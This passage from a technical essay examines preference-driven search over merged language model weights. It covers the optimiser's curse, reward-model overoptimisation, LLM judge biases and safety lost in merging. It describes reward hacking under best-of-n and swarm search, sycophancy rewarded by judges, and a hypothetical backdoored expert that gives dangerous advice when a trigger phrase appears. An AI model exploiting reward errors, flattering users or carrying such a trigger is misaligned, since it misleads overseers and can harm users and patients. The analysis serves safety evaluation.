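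Merging adapters can transfer skills between similar tasks, but a large public collection may contain nothing similar enough. When the pool contained adapters that Liu and colleagues had trained on the other 61 tasks, merging worked better than it did with public adapters. The benefit shrank as they removed the most relevant adapters, and after they removed the best 20, it was close to the benefit from using random numbers.

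This matters for *Model Swarms* because its ten experts came from one team, one base model and nearly identical training settings. A developer who downloads ten unrelated adapters may get much less from the search. Liu and colleagues didn't test *Model Swarms* or use preferences as a target, so the size of the difference is unknown.

On 20 of the tasks, they also compared gradient descent with black-box optimisation, which doesn't use gradients, for choosing one coefficient per adapter. With 30 public adapters, gradient descent reached 60.7% and black-box optimisation 59.0%. Going from 20 adapters to 30 improved the results of gradient descent but slightly worsened those of black-box optimisation. The black-box method probably needed more than its 100 steps to search the larger pool. Too little searching could also explain why *Model Swarms* stopped improving beyond four experts.

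The main findings held up on a second model, Qwen3-4B, with a pool of 1,956 adapters. LoraHub did worse there than using no adapter (54.2% compared with 57.8%) unless its pool included the new adapter.

Merging may help more when there are only ten examples per task. The method of Liu and colleagues scored 57.8% with public adapters, while a new adapter scored 54.6%. But the same table also gives 57.8% for the unmodified model. Its earlier score on Llama was 46.7%, and the number of training examples can't affect that score. The unmodified model's 57.8% matches the Qwen result, so it may be a copying error. If it is correct, merging did no better than the unmodified model.

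For preferences, the equivalent of a new adapter is one trained on the user's comparisons. If the nurse supplies 100 comparisons, a search over existing experts should have to beat DPO on those same comparisons. Bayesian Pairwise Merging lost to this baseline in most of its tests. *Model Swarms* beat DPO on its reward-model targets, but that DPO model was trained on a reward model's scores for 200 instructions, not an individual's comparisons.

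### Reproducing the preference results

Later results from the original team are mixed. *Heterogeneous Swarms* reports that on WoW, its one dataset where a language model judges the answers, *Model Swarms* scored 0.540 and greedy soup scored 0.565. Greedy soup evaluates only about 19 models when it starts with ten experts, so the search that uses more computation doesn't always win on judged quality. *Model Swarms* beat greedy soup on most of the other 11 datasets, including GSM8K, where it scored 0.459 against 0.330.

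*Data Swarms* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same velocity formula to models that write test questions. One of its objectives is called "personalized", but it measures how closely the generated questions resemble those that real users ask, not which answers anyone prefers. Success on it therefore isn't a second demonstration of preference search.

The swarm experiments by Wang, Xu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues provide outside evidence that a swarm can improve task performance. But neither team repeated the experiments on verbose and concise rewards or on the annotators' chosen topics.

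A convincing reproduction would use a current model and outside raters who don't know which system wrote each answer. It would compare the search with a prompted model, a plain average and a well-tuned DPO policy, and give DPO as many scored answers as the search uses. To test whether the search fits personal preferences, it would also have several people with different tastes judge answers to the same prompts, and check whether each person prefers the model fitted to them over the models fitted to the others.

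## Choosing a winner when scores are noisy or exploitable

A search keeps the candidate with the highest score, so any error that raises a candidate's score also raises its chance of winning. This happens even if the utility function expresses exactly the right preference. Some of the error is random, because the 200 prompts are only a sample of what people might ask. The rest comes from the reward model, which may overrate certain answers whichever prompts are used.

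### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who always pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased (right on average). Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\hat v_i$ its estimate. If $w$ is the option with the highest estimate and $b$ is the truly best one, then

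$$\hat v_w - v_w \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b$$

because $w$ has at least as high an estimate as $b$ and no higher a true value. The right-hand side averages zero, since $b$ is the same option however the estimates turn out. The left-hand side is the amount by which the winner falls short of its estimate, so this shortfall averages zero or more.

The shortfall grows with the number of options. If the options are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, the winner's score exceeds its true value on average by 0.85 standard errors with three options, 1.54 with ten, and about 2.75 with 200. A model with a true accuracy near 0.50, tested on 200 questions, has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/200} = 0.035$. The best of 200 such models therefore scores around 0.60, even though its true accuracy is 0.50.

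Real differences between the options reduce the shortfall, but by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values are one standard error apart, their original paper gave a shortfall of 0.22 standard errors, which a later correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised to 0.54. At that spacing, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time, so picking the top scorer can be sensible even though its score is too high to report as an estimate of its true value.

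Shared test questions also reduce the shortfall. If all the candidates answer the same 200 questions and the questions happen to be easy, every score rises together and the ranking stays the same. Only the errors that differ between candidates affect which one wins. If $\sigma$ is the standard error, $\rho$ is the correlation between any two candidates' errors and $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, then the shortfall for equally good candidates is

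$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_N$$

If every candidate has 50% accuracy and any two are both right or both wrong on 90% of the questions, their correlation is 0.8. The shortfall for 200 candidates then falls from 0.097 to 0.043. Merges of the same ten experts probably agree on many questions, so 0.043 is the more realistic figure for a swarm.

However, a swarm tests many more than 200 candidates. A full-length run checks 1,020, so 200 runs check 204,000. If those candidates were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would look about 0.16 better than it is. *GeNeX* (2026) calls selection that adapts too closely to one validation set "validation overfitting", and lists small sets and many checks among the causes.

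Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. It treats each score as a noisy measurement and pulls it towards the value expected beforehand. If candidates' true accuracies vary around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best estimate for one that scored 0.60 is

$$0.50 + \frac{0.02^2}{0.02^2 + 0.035^2}\times 0.10 \approx 0.52$$

Ben-Haim (2019) objects in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* that the decision maker needs a source for these distributions. In a search, the developer can estimate them partly from the candidates' own scores, by measuring how much the scores vary and working out how much of that variation is chance. When all the candidates have the same standard error and the same prior, the correction makes the winner's score more accurate but leaves the ranking unchanged.

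### Validation and test scores in *Model Swarms*

Feng and colleagues kept the result with the best validation score from 200 to 1,000 runs, then tested it on new questions. The difference between the two scores reflects both selection and any difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions. The plain average of the ten experts helps separate the two effects. It was not chosen by validation score, so any change in its score is due to the questions.

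| Target | Search, validation | Search, test | Change | Plain average's change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLGraph | 0.730 | 0.672 | −0.058 | 0.000 | −0.058 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.443 | 0.254 | −0.189 | −0.108 | −0.081 |
| MMLU | 0.605 | 0.583 | −0.022 | +0.005 | −0.027 |
| GSM8K | 0.395 | 0.459 | +0.064 | +0.082 | −0.018 |
| General reward | 0.646 | 0.621 | −0.025 | −0.013 | −0.012 |
| Verbose reward | 0.780 | 0.770 | −0.010 | −0.003 | −0.007 |
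| Concise reward | 0.651 | 0.639 | −0.012 | −0.010 | −0.002 |

On GSM8K, the search's winner scored higher on the test questions than on the validation questions, but the plain average improved by even more. The test questions were therefore probably easier, and selection probably still inflated the winner's validation score slightly, consistent with the optimiser's curse. The last column is negative in every row, and the same difference is negative for HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and AbstainQA, but not for RealToxicityPrompts, where the search lost less than the plain average did. The individual differences are uncertain because most validation sets had only 200 questions. MMLU-Pro's had 70, which may explain why its gap is the largest.

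The curse inflated the validation scores, but it didn't create the main gains. On NLGraph, the search's test score was still 0.104 above the best competing method. Feng and colleagues found significant improvements at the 1% level on four of nine datasets, including NLGraph and GSM8K. On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the improvements weren't significant even at the 10% level.

Since 73% of runs beat the best competing method, the result doesn't depend entirely on picking the luckiest run. But the best competitor scored 0.568 on both MMLU and NLGraph, and the average run scored below that on MMLU (0.557) and only slightly above it on NLGraph (0.585). These averages appear to be test scores. If so, both reported winners scored about 2.4 standard deviations above the average run on questions not used to choose them, so the choice reflected real differences between runs as well as noise.

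The reward-model scores changed least between the validation and test sets, perhaps because 200 answers are enough to estimate a model's typical length quite precisely. However, the same reward model scored both sets. If it overrates some kind of answer, it will do so on both, and the gap will stay small.

### Overoptimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy exploits this kind of error. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised policies against a proxy and recorded the gold score.

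They measured how far a policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much likelier the new policy is to write them than the old one. For best-of-$n$ sampling, there is a simple formula. Let $u$ be an answer's rank under the proxy, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The original policy's ranks are uniform, while the best of $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

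$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

because $\mathbb{E}[\ln u]$ is $-1/n$ for the selected answer. Choosing the best of 16 answers moves the policy by 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and choosing the best of 8,192 moves it by 8.01.

With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score for best-of-$n$ followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

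where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy's size and training data. The score rises, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. As an illustration, take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. The best of 16 answers scores 0.90, the best of 148 scores 1.00, and the best of 8,192 scores 0.83. The largest sample has the highest proxy score but does worse than a sample of 16. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed that it held up to 60,000.

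The fall comes mainly from answers unlike the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Noise alone can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent normal noise, a higher proxy score still predicts a higher gold score, though the predicted gain is reduced by the same kind of factor as in the Bayesian correction above.

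Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, the proxies did little better than chance, so one person's choices may be too few to train a whole reward model. The models were from the GPT-3 family, so the exact numbers are out of date, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same overoptimization pattern in methods such as DPO that train no separate reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't remove it.

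**How far to optimise.** Recent work gives more guidance on the amount of optimisation a reward model can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the true gain:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward between answers, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The argument resembles the one for the optimiser's curse. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and from the data we can learn at most which of the relevant ones is best. The expected best of $N$ normal draws grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. Nobody knows $p$ in practice, but the formula suggests that ten times as many comparisons justify a KL budget about 2.3 nats larger.

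To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and took the best of up to 8,192 answers. The peak gold score fitted $\sqrt{\ln M}$ closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.970 to 0.992 for clean labels and 0.947 to 0.963 for noisy ones. But for the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ fitted almost as well (an $R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992, with clean labels and best-of-$n$). The experiments are strong evidence that extra data brings slowly diminishing gains, and weaker evidence for the exact formula. They involved no human judgements or policy training.

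Other researchers have changed the selection rule. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-$n$ sampling suffers from reward hacking when $n$ is large, and proposes a method that accounts for the reward model's uncertainty and doesn't get worse as $n$ grows. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) argues that win rate in pairwise comparisons is a better measure than average true reward, and proves that the earlier alternatives to best-of-$n$ are suboptimal by that measure. Plain best-of-$n$ still allows reward hacking, but the paper offers a simple variant that provably eliminates it. These results are about choosing among answers to one prompt and don't directly cover choosing among whole models.

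### Whether searching over weights is safer

A search over merges usually has no KL penalty, but it is limited to a few dimensions. By the affine-span argument, ten experts give it only nine. Reinforcement learning can change every weight it trains, so it has many more ways to find answers that a reward model scores too high.

Searching only a few dimensions protects against reward exploitation only if none of them leads to answers the reward model overrates. If the reward model overrates long answers and one of the ten experts is long-winded, the search can lengthen every answer by moving in a single direction. Limiting the number of candidates reduces how much chance can inflate the winner's score, but it doesn't prevent this problem, because a model that exploits a consistent error gains on nearly every prompt.

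The missing KL penalty may matter less than it seems. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although they warn that this could depend on the training settings. But a swarm's stopping rule depends on the proxy score, which can keep rising after true quality has peaked. A developer can still estimate the winner's KL divergence by sampling its answers and comparing their probabilities under the winner and the base model. That estimate wouldn't give a safe limit, because best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning peaked at very different KL values in the same study.

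No published study seems to have plotted gold scores against proxy scores during a swarm search. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports such curves for a merged reward model and finds less reward hacking than with an ordinary one. Like WARM, however, it merges reward model weights and doesn't search over policies.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on policies. Its evolution strategy tries about 30 random changes to all of a model's weights at each step. The researchers trained models to write concisely and report that reinforcement learning tended to exploit the reward unless they added a penalty, while models trained with the evolution strategy kept behaving reasonably without one.

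Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that an evolution strategy improves the average score of a neighbourhood of models, which is harder to exploit than the score of a single model. If they are right, the advantage may not extend to swarms, because a swarm returns the highest-scoring point any particle has visited, even if all the points around it score badly. They also searched billions of dimensions, so their results can't show whether searching only nine is safer.

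The missing measurement would take fairly little compute. A researcher could train a proxy on a gold model's labels, run the swarm against the proxy, and have the gold model score each new global best on 200 prompts. With no more than 51 global bests, that would take at most 10,200 gold scores.

### Checking the winner

The first three checks below look for a problem, and the last two try to fix it.

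1. **Fresh test prompts.** The developer sets these aside before the search and uses them only for the final winner and the models it has to beat. With 1,000 questions and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 0.016. Testing ten finalists and keeping the best brings the optimiser's curse back, with a shortfall of up to 0.024 if their errors are independent.

2. **A second reward model.** This should have a different base model and different training data, and should score the same answers. If the first model's score keeps rising during the search while the second's levels off or falls, the search is probably exploiting the first. Agreement is less informative, because reward models tend to make similar mistakes. Both may overrate length, for instance.

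3. **Human comparison.** People who don't know which model wrote each answer compare the winner with the plain average, as well as with the best starting expert. With 25 comparisons, the number Feng and colleagues used for each topic, the standard error is about 0.10. If people prefer the winner 55% of the time, it takes about 400 comparisons to distinguish that from an even split.

4. **Early stopping.** If the winner fails a check, an earlier version may pass. The developer saves each new global best, scores them all with the second reward model, and goes back to the one with the highest score. The second reward model has then helped to choose the winner, so the chosen version needs another test with fresh prompts and human judges.

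5. **Uncertainty penalties.** The developer can also rerun the search with several reward models and subtract a multiple of their disagreement from the average score. Suppose three models, on a common scale, give candidate X scores of 0.80, 0.40 and 0.90, and give Y scores of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.65. X has the higher average, 0.70 against 0.65. Subtracting half the standard deviation lowers X to 0.59 but leaves Y at about 0.65, so Y wins. The penalty can't correct a mistake that all three reward models share, because on that point they don't disagree.

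## When the target preference is wrongly specified

The model a search selects can do well on fresh prompts and still be the wrong model, because the score it maximised may reflect the wrong preference. Adding validation prompts makes the estimate of that score more accurate but doesn't correct the preference it reflects.

### Length standing in for thoroughness

The verbose score in *Model Swarms* is a clear example of a wrongly specified preference. It averages an answer's length percentile with its general quality score, so padding an answer from the 50th to the 90th percentile of length raises the verbose score as long as the general score falls by less than 0.40.

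SLERP, a baseline that merges models along an arc instead of a straight line, produced a model with a general score of only 0.316 in the tests by Feng and colleagues, about half the plain average's 0.612. But the SLERP model's verbose score was higher, at 0.611 against 0.572, which by the formula means its answers averaged about the 91st percentile of length. A search for thoroughness guided by the verbose score would therefore keep the SLERP model and discard the plain average.

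Trained reward models pick up similar shortcuts from their data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite an answer to each of 100 queries to add more of that feature. A second rewrite removed the feature, so that both versions contained any side effects of rewriting. Three people, four reward models and three LLM judges evaluated each pair.

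The reward models preferred the version with more of the feature in over 60% of cases. They contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. On jargon and vagueness, they contradicted it more than half the time. Some of the disagreement is probably noise in the human judgments, because a majority vote among three people can go either way when their preferences are weak.

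The training data contained weaker versions of some of these preferences. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and the figure for jargon was 54.4%. A bias test needs human judgements because people may share a model's preference. Both the models and people strongly favoured lists, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority only about 15% of the time.

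### Biases of LLM judges

LLM judges have their own preferences about presentation. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers that deserved a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for one kind of answer minus the share for the other, so zero means no bias.

| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
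| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Soumik describes formatting as the dominant bias for every model, though Llama's length bias was slightly larger. Two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on 30 of the pairs, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. All five judges recognised that a longer answer was better when the shorter one had been cut off, so a judge biased towards length can still detect missing content. These are small tests of models from 2024 and 2025.

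Soumik found almost no position bias (at most 0.04) when the two answers were identical, but other 2026 studies found that order matters a good deal when the answers differ. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares answers that contain advertising, swapping the order changed the verdicts of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in 21% to 32% of cases. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave conflicting verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries after a swap. It picked the second summary both times for 794 of those pairs, and the first both times for only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave conflicting verdicts on 142 pairs and had a much weaker preference for either position.

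*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) helps reconcile these results. The judges in its control test rated every pair of identical plain answers a tie, but order affected their verdicts once one answer had citation-like formatting. A test with identical answers can therefore miss a position bias that appears in real comparisons.

A judge that changes its verdict when two answers swap positions isn't necessarily biased toward one position. In *LLMAdBench*, GPT-5.4 often changed its verdict but showed no detectable overall preference for either position, so it may just be inconsistent. Position doesn't matter if the judge rates one answer at a time, as Gemini did in *Model Swarms*, but formatting and length still do.

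**Self-preference.** In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the effect, so the models may be responding to a familiar style or to the kinds of evidence they favour.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after controlling for quality and each judge's severity. But the judges were rating selections they had made rather than text they had written, so they had no writing style of their own to recognise. Labels did affect their ratings, which averaged 5.16 for their own selections when the label was correct and 4.60 when it named another model.

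Explicit criteria don't reliably remove self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that it persisted even among the outputs most predictable to each judge, at 1.48 on coding tasks and 1.03 on health questions, where 1 means no self-preference. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with human labels and unrelated judges, and found self-preference for most combinations of judge and related model.

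Models' tendency to favour their own work when judging can be small. In *AgentLens* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same coding sessions, produced by both models, and their scores differed on average by about 4% of the scale. Half of the self-favouring came from "pleasantness", the most subjective criterion.

A search over merges is partly protected from self-preference because the candidates usually share a base model, so a judge that favours that model's family raises all their scores. The risk is greater if one expert was trained on text that the judge wrote, because giving that expert more weight in the merge could raise the score without improving the answers.

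Soumik's most successful remedy for judge bias asks the judge for rubric scores and step-by-step reasoning, runs each comparison in both orders, and records a tie if the verdicts conflict. It raised agreement with human labels by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reached 71.0%. Swapping the order can't remove a formatting bias, though, because a judge that favours markdown will pick the markdown answer in either position. Converting all the answers to plain text would help, unless formatting is part of what the user wants.

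### Correcting for length

Training a reward model to ignore length, the obvious remedy for length bias, can reverse the bias. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) tried a length-only correction and a gentler method that reweights the training comparisons. It used RM-Bench, where the more elaborately styled answer is correct on easy questions and wrong on hard ones.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
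|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 74.0 |
| Length-only correction | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 64.6 |
| Gentler reweighting | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 72.5 |

The length-only correction raised accuracy by 30 points on the hard questions but lowered it by 41 on the easy ones, where the correct answer was also the more elaborate one. This left the reward model below chance on the easy questions. This result comes from a single run, but *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a similar problem on maths questions, where an older reward model rewarded verbosity and some state-of-the-art models penalised correct answers for being long.

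Correcting a reward model's reliance on one feature can also increase its reliance on another. If long answers in the training data also tend to be confident and agreeable, a model that can no longer use length may reward confidence and agreeableness more. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) identifies sycophancy and expressed confidence as the most likely substitutes.

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected for the features they studied by adding comparisons in which the answer with more of a feature lost. This helped without lowering RewardBench scores, but it only reduced the reward models' disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%.

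For the nurse, a better measure of thoroughness might be the share of her required points that an answer covers. The developer could track this share and the answer's length for each new global best. If length keeps rising while coverage stays flat, the search is rewarding padding.

### Safety behaviour missing from the score

Suppose a developer searches for a good medical model and uses exam questions as the utility function. Refusing to help with a deliberate overdose doesn't raise the exam score, so the search can lose that behaviour without lowering the score, and probably will if the changes that improve exam answers also weaken it.

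Merging alone can reduce safety. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) interpolated between the instruction-tuned and base versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. As the base model's share rose, scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell towards the base model's level of about 43% to 60%. Scores for hazardous knowledge barely changed, so the merged models didn't seem to gain dangerous knowledge.

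The paper argues that such a merge is at least as safe as the base model, and so adds no new risk because the base model is already public. But a merged model can behave differently from both parents, so it could be less safe than the base model. The base model is also the wrong comparison for a hospital that replaces an instruction-tuned model with the merge, because its patients lose whatever safety the old model had.

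Safety behaviour can also dominate a merged model. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) combined a model trained to refuse harmful requests with one trained to classify them. The merged model still refused harmful requests but retained little of the ability to classify them. The paper attributes this to the refusal model's weight changes being four to five times larger per layer. A harmful expert with larger changes could override safety behaviour in the same way. The paper cites earlier work by Hammoud and colleagues, who found that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety.

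Counting refusals won't catch every failure. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes merged models that begin with a refusal but then give partial instructions, often in language mild enough to pass a toxicity classifier. Others refuse harmless medical questions. A developer should read complete answers to both dangerous and ordinary requests.

There are several ways to preserve safety when merging or fine-tuning:

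- *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) averages the models from before and after fine-tuning. This reduced the loss of safety and restored much of the lost ability to follow instructions.
- *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only selected layers with a safe model. It also tests SafeLoRA, which projects a LoRA update onto directions associated with safety training.
- In a search, the developer can add a safety gate to the utility function, or at least test each new global best on dangerous requests.

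These merging studies used fixed recipes, so they don't show how much safety a search guided only by a domain score would lose. A search can improve safety when the utility function measures it. When Feng and colleagues optimised for low toxicity, their search reached a test score of 0.956, compared with 0.860 for the best single expert.

### Whether a harmful expert can spread

As explained earlier, a harmful expert can influence *Model Swarms* without becoming the global best. A bad model can also become the global best under a good utility function. Feng and colleagues' claim that the search is robust to harmful experts assumes that neither can happen.

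A utility function can only screen out harm that it measures. Someone could train an expert that solves maths problems very well but gives dangerous advice whenever a certain phrase appears. If none of the 200 validation questions contains the phrase, this expert could easily score highest. It would then become the global best and pull every other particle towards itself.

Even an expert with a poor score will probably get into the mix at the start. Each of the ten interpolated particles combines two of the ten experts, so it has a 20% chance of including the harmful one. The chance that at least one does is

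$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

The chance that at least one of the other 19 particles starts with a velocity pointing straight at the harmful expert is $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or about 0.62. If such a particle didn't already contain the harmful expert, its first step gives that expert a mixing coefficient of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, assuming a step length of 0.5, inertia of 0.2, coefficients that sum to 1 and random factors of 1.

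The utility function still offers some protection. If the harmful expert lowers the measured score, the search will tend not to select particles that contain a lot of it. But the utility function offers no protection against harm that the score doesn't measure.

The push away from the global worst can also backfire. The lowest scorer on a medical exam might be a cautious expert that refuses too many questions. The search would then push the other particles away from caution.

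Feng and colleagues also describe a way to remove an expert's influence after the search, by replaying the updates without any global-best or global-worst terms that came from that expert. They call this a technical guarantee, but it has the same gap, because the interpolated particles and starting velocities may still depend on that expert.

A developer who has recorded the winning model's mixing coefficients can remove a harmful expert directly. If the nonzero coefficients are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and the last belongs to the harmful expert, removing it and rescaling the other two gives 0.56 and 0.44. The result is a new model that needs testing again. Its coefficients also come from a search that the harmful expert influenced, so it is better to rerun the search without that expert, and better still to screen the experts before searching at all.

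### Modelling the wrong person

A utility function may fit someone other than the intended user. For example, a developer who knows only that the user is a nurse may fill in the rest from a stereotype. Scores based on descriptions are also unreliable. Paraphrasing the description of the simulated ward clinician reversed its preference between two models.

A personalised method may also give everyone nearly the same model. *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods that generate a LoRA adapter from a user's history. One of them, P2P, first summarises the history as a written profile. Its adapters for different users had an average cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. The average for the paper's own method, also called WASP, was 0.572.

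Different adapters aren't necessarily better, so the researchers also swapped histories between users, which is a good test of whether a method has learned anything about the individual. With WASP, a user's own history did at least as well as both another user's history and no personalisation in 58.0% of cases, compared with 44.2% for P2P.

**Too few comparisons.** Even honest choices can misrepresent a person's preference by chance. Suppose the nurse prefers the more detailed answer 70% of the time. In five comparisons, there is a 16% chance that she will pick the less detailed one more often. With 25 comparisons, the chance is under 2%. A developer can check for this by refitting the preference weights on random halves of her choices. If the two halves lead to different models, there isn't enough data to choose between them.

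Xie and colleagues used film ratings to test how well methods track changing preferences. Synthetic users liked or disliked four genres, and a second batch of ratings confirmed some of these preferences, reversed others and left the rest unmentioned. The table shows how often each method then predicted the user's current preference.

| Preference in the second batch | Adapter from first batch only | Adapter fine-tuned on all ratings | All ratings in the prompt | WASP, updated |
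|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 99.3% | 78.3% | 59.9% | 100.0% |
| Reversed | 1.0% | 51.4% | 50.3% | 100.0% |
| Not mentioned | 99.3% | 64.7% | 55.2% | 99.7% |

The adapter from the first batch was almost always wrong about reversed preferences because it had learned the old ones so well. The fine-tuned adapter performed at chance, possibly because the old and new ratings cancelled out. Putting all the ratings in the prompt barely worked even for preferences that hadn't changed, so that method's failure may have little to do with drift.

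WASP got its perfect score after training on 96,000 episodes in the same format, and Xie and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. On real product reviews in date order, updating the adapter raised word overlap with what the user wrote only from 0.329 to 0.336. Real preferences may change less, or less clearly, than those in the synthetic test.

WASP's rule for when to update could work as a warning sign for other methods. For each new batch of interactions, it measures how much worse the personalised model predicts the user's responses than the unpersonalised one does. It adds this "surprise" $u_t$ to a running total that can't go below zero:

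$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + u_t)$$

If the surprises are 0.10, −0.30, 0.20 and 0.15, the totals are 0.10, 0, 0.20 and 0.35. With a threshold of 0.25, the method updates the adapter after the fourth batch. One odd batch often isn't enough to trigger an update, but several in a row are.

A developer who fits mixing coefficients to comparisons could also give older choices less weight. Suppose the nurse made 80 choices that favoured brevity and then 20 that favoured detail. With equal weights, the fitted coefficients would favour brevity. If each choice counts 5% less than the one after it, the last 20 carry about 65% of the weight. The estimate also becomes less precise, because the 100 choices then provide only as much information as about 39 equally weighted ones, and with little data it is hard to tell a change of mind from noise.

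### Preferences that are harmful to satisfy

Satisfying a user's preferences can do harm even when the reward model captures them accurately. A user who enjoys praise may keep choosing flattering answers, and a personal reward model that fits those choices will reward flattery. Collecting more of this user's comparisons only makes the model reward flattery more reliably.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested for sycophancy using questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy. People chose the more sycophantic answer about half the time, and reward models chose it at a similar rate. LLM judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, so a search guided by one of these judges could produce a model that is more sycophantic than most users want.

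The human average of about 50% could reflect either indifference to flattery or disagreement about it. If half the people liked flattery and half disliked it, a personalised reward model would learn to flatter the people who like it. This is an inference, since the study didn't test personalised models or report individual tastes. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that agreement with a user's beliefs is one of the best predictors of human preference. This is compatible with the 50% figure because the rewritten answers added effusive praise, which may put people off in a way that quiet agreement doesn't.

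If a user always prefers arguments for their own political position, a policy trained on those choices may give one-sided answers that no longer mention good objections, and the user would probably rate those answers highly.

The argument for limiting personalisation is that a comparison records which answer someone liked on first reading, often before they could know whether the answer was true. Other people may also bear the consequences. If a model agrees with a nurse's mistaken idea about a dose, the patient may be harmed even if the nurse is satisfied with the answer. On this view, personalisation can change the tone, length and choice of examples, but shouldn't change factual claims or remove important warnings.

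The argument for user autonomy is that adults can decide what they want to read. Someone preparing for a debate has good reason to ask for only one side, and a person who has had a bad day may want encouragement instead of criticism. A developer who overrules these choices imposes another preference, which may be no wiser.

The autonomy argument is stronger when a user knowingly asks for a one-sided brief than when they receive one because a reward model found a pattern in 50 comparisons. Feng and colleagues suggest running separate searches for two conflicting goals and letting the user mix the resulting models with a slider. This would make the choice visible, but it would not protect other people, such as the nurse's patient, if the user chose more flattery.

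Behavioural scores such as engagement need particular caution because a click shows that something attracted attention, but not that the person was glad to have seen it. Feng and colleagues mention engagement with social media posts and clicks on advertisements as possible utility functions, and acknowledge that such uses could be good or bad. They also warn that someone could deliberately choose a harmful utility function, such as one that rewards toxicity or political bias.

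### Comparing the score's ranking with people's ranking

Before starting a search, a developer can find many of these errors by scoring a few contrasting models with the utility function, having people rank the same models without seeing the scores, and comparing the two rankings.

The models should differ in the qualities that the developer suspects the score misjudges. A useful set might contain the plain average of the experts, that same model instructed to pad its answers, the same model instructed to flatter the user, the best starting expert, and a model with weak safety training. For a personal utility function, the intended user should rank the models.

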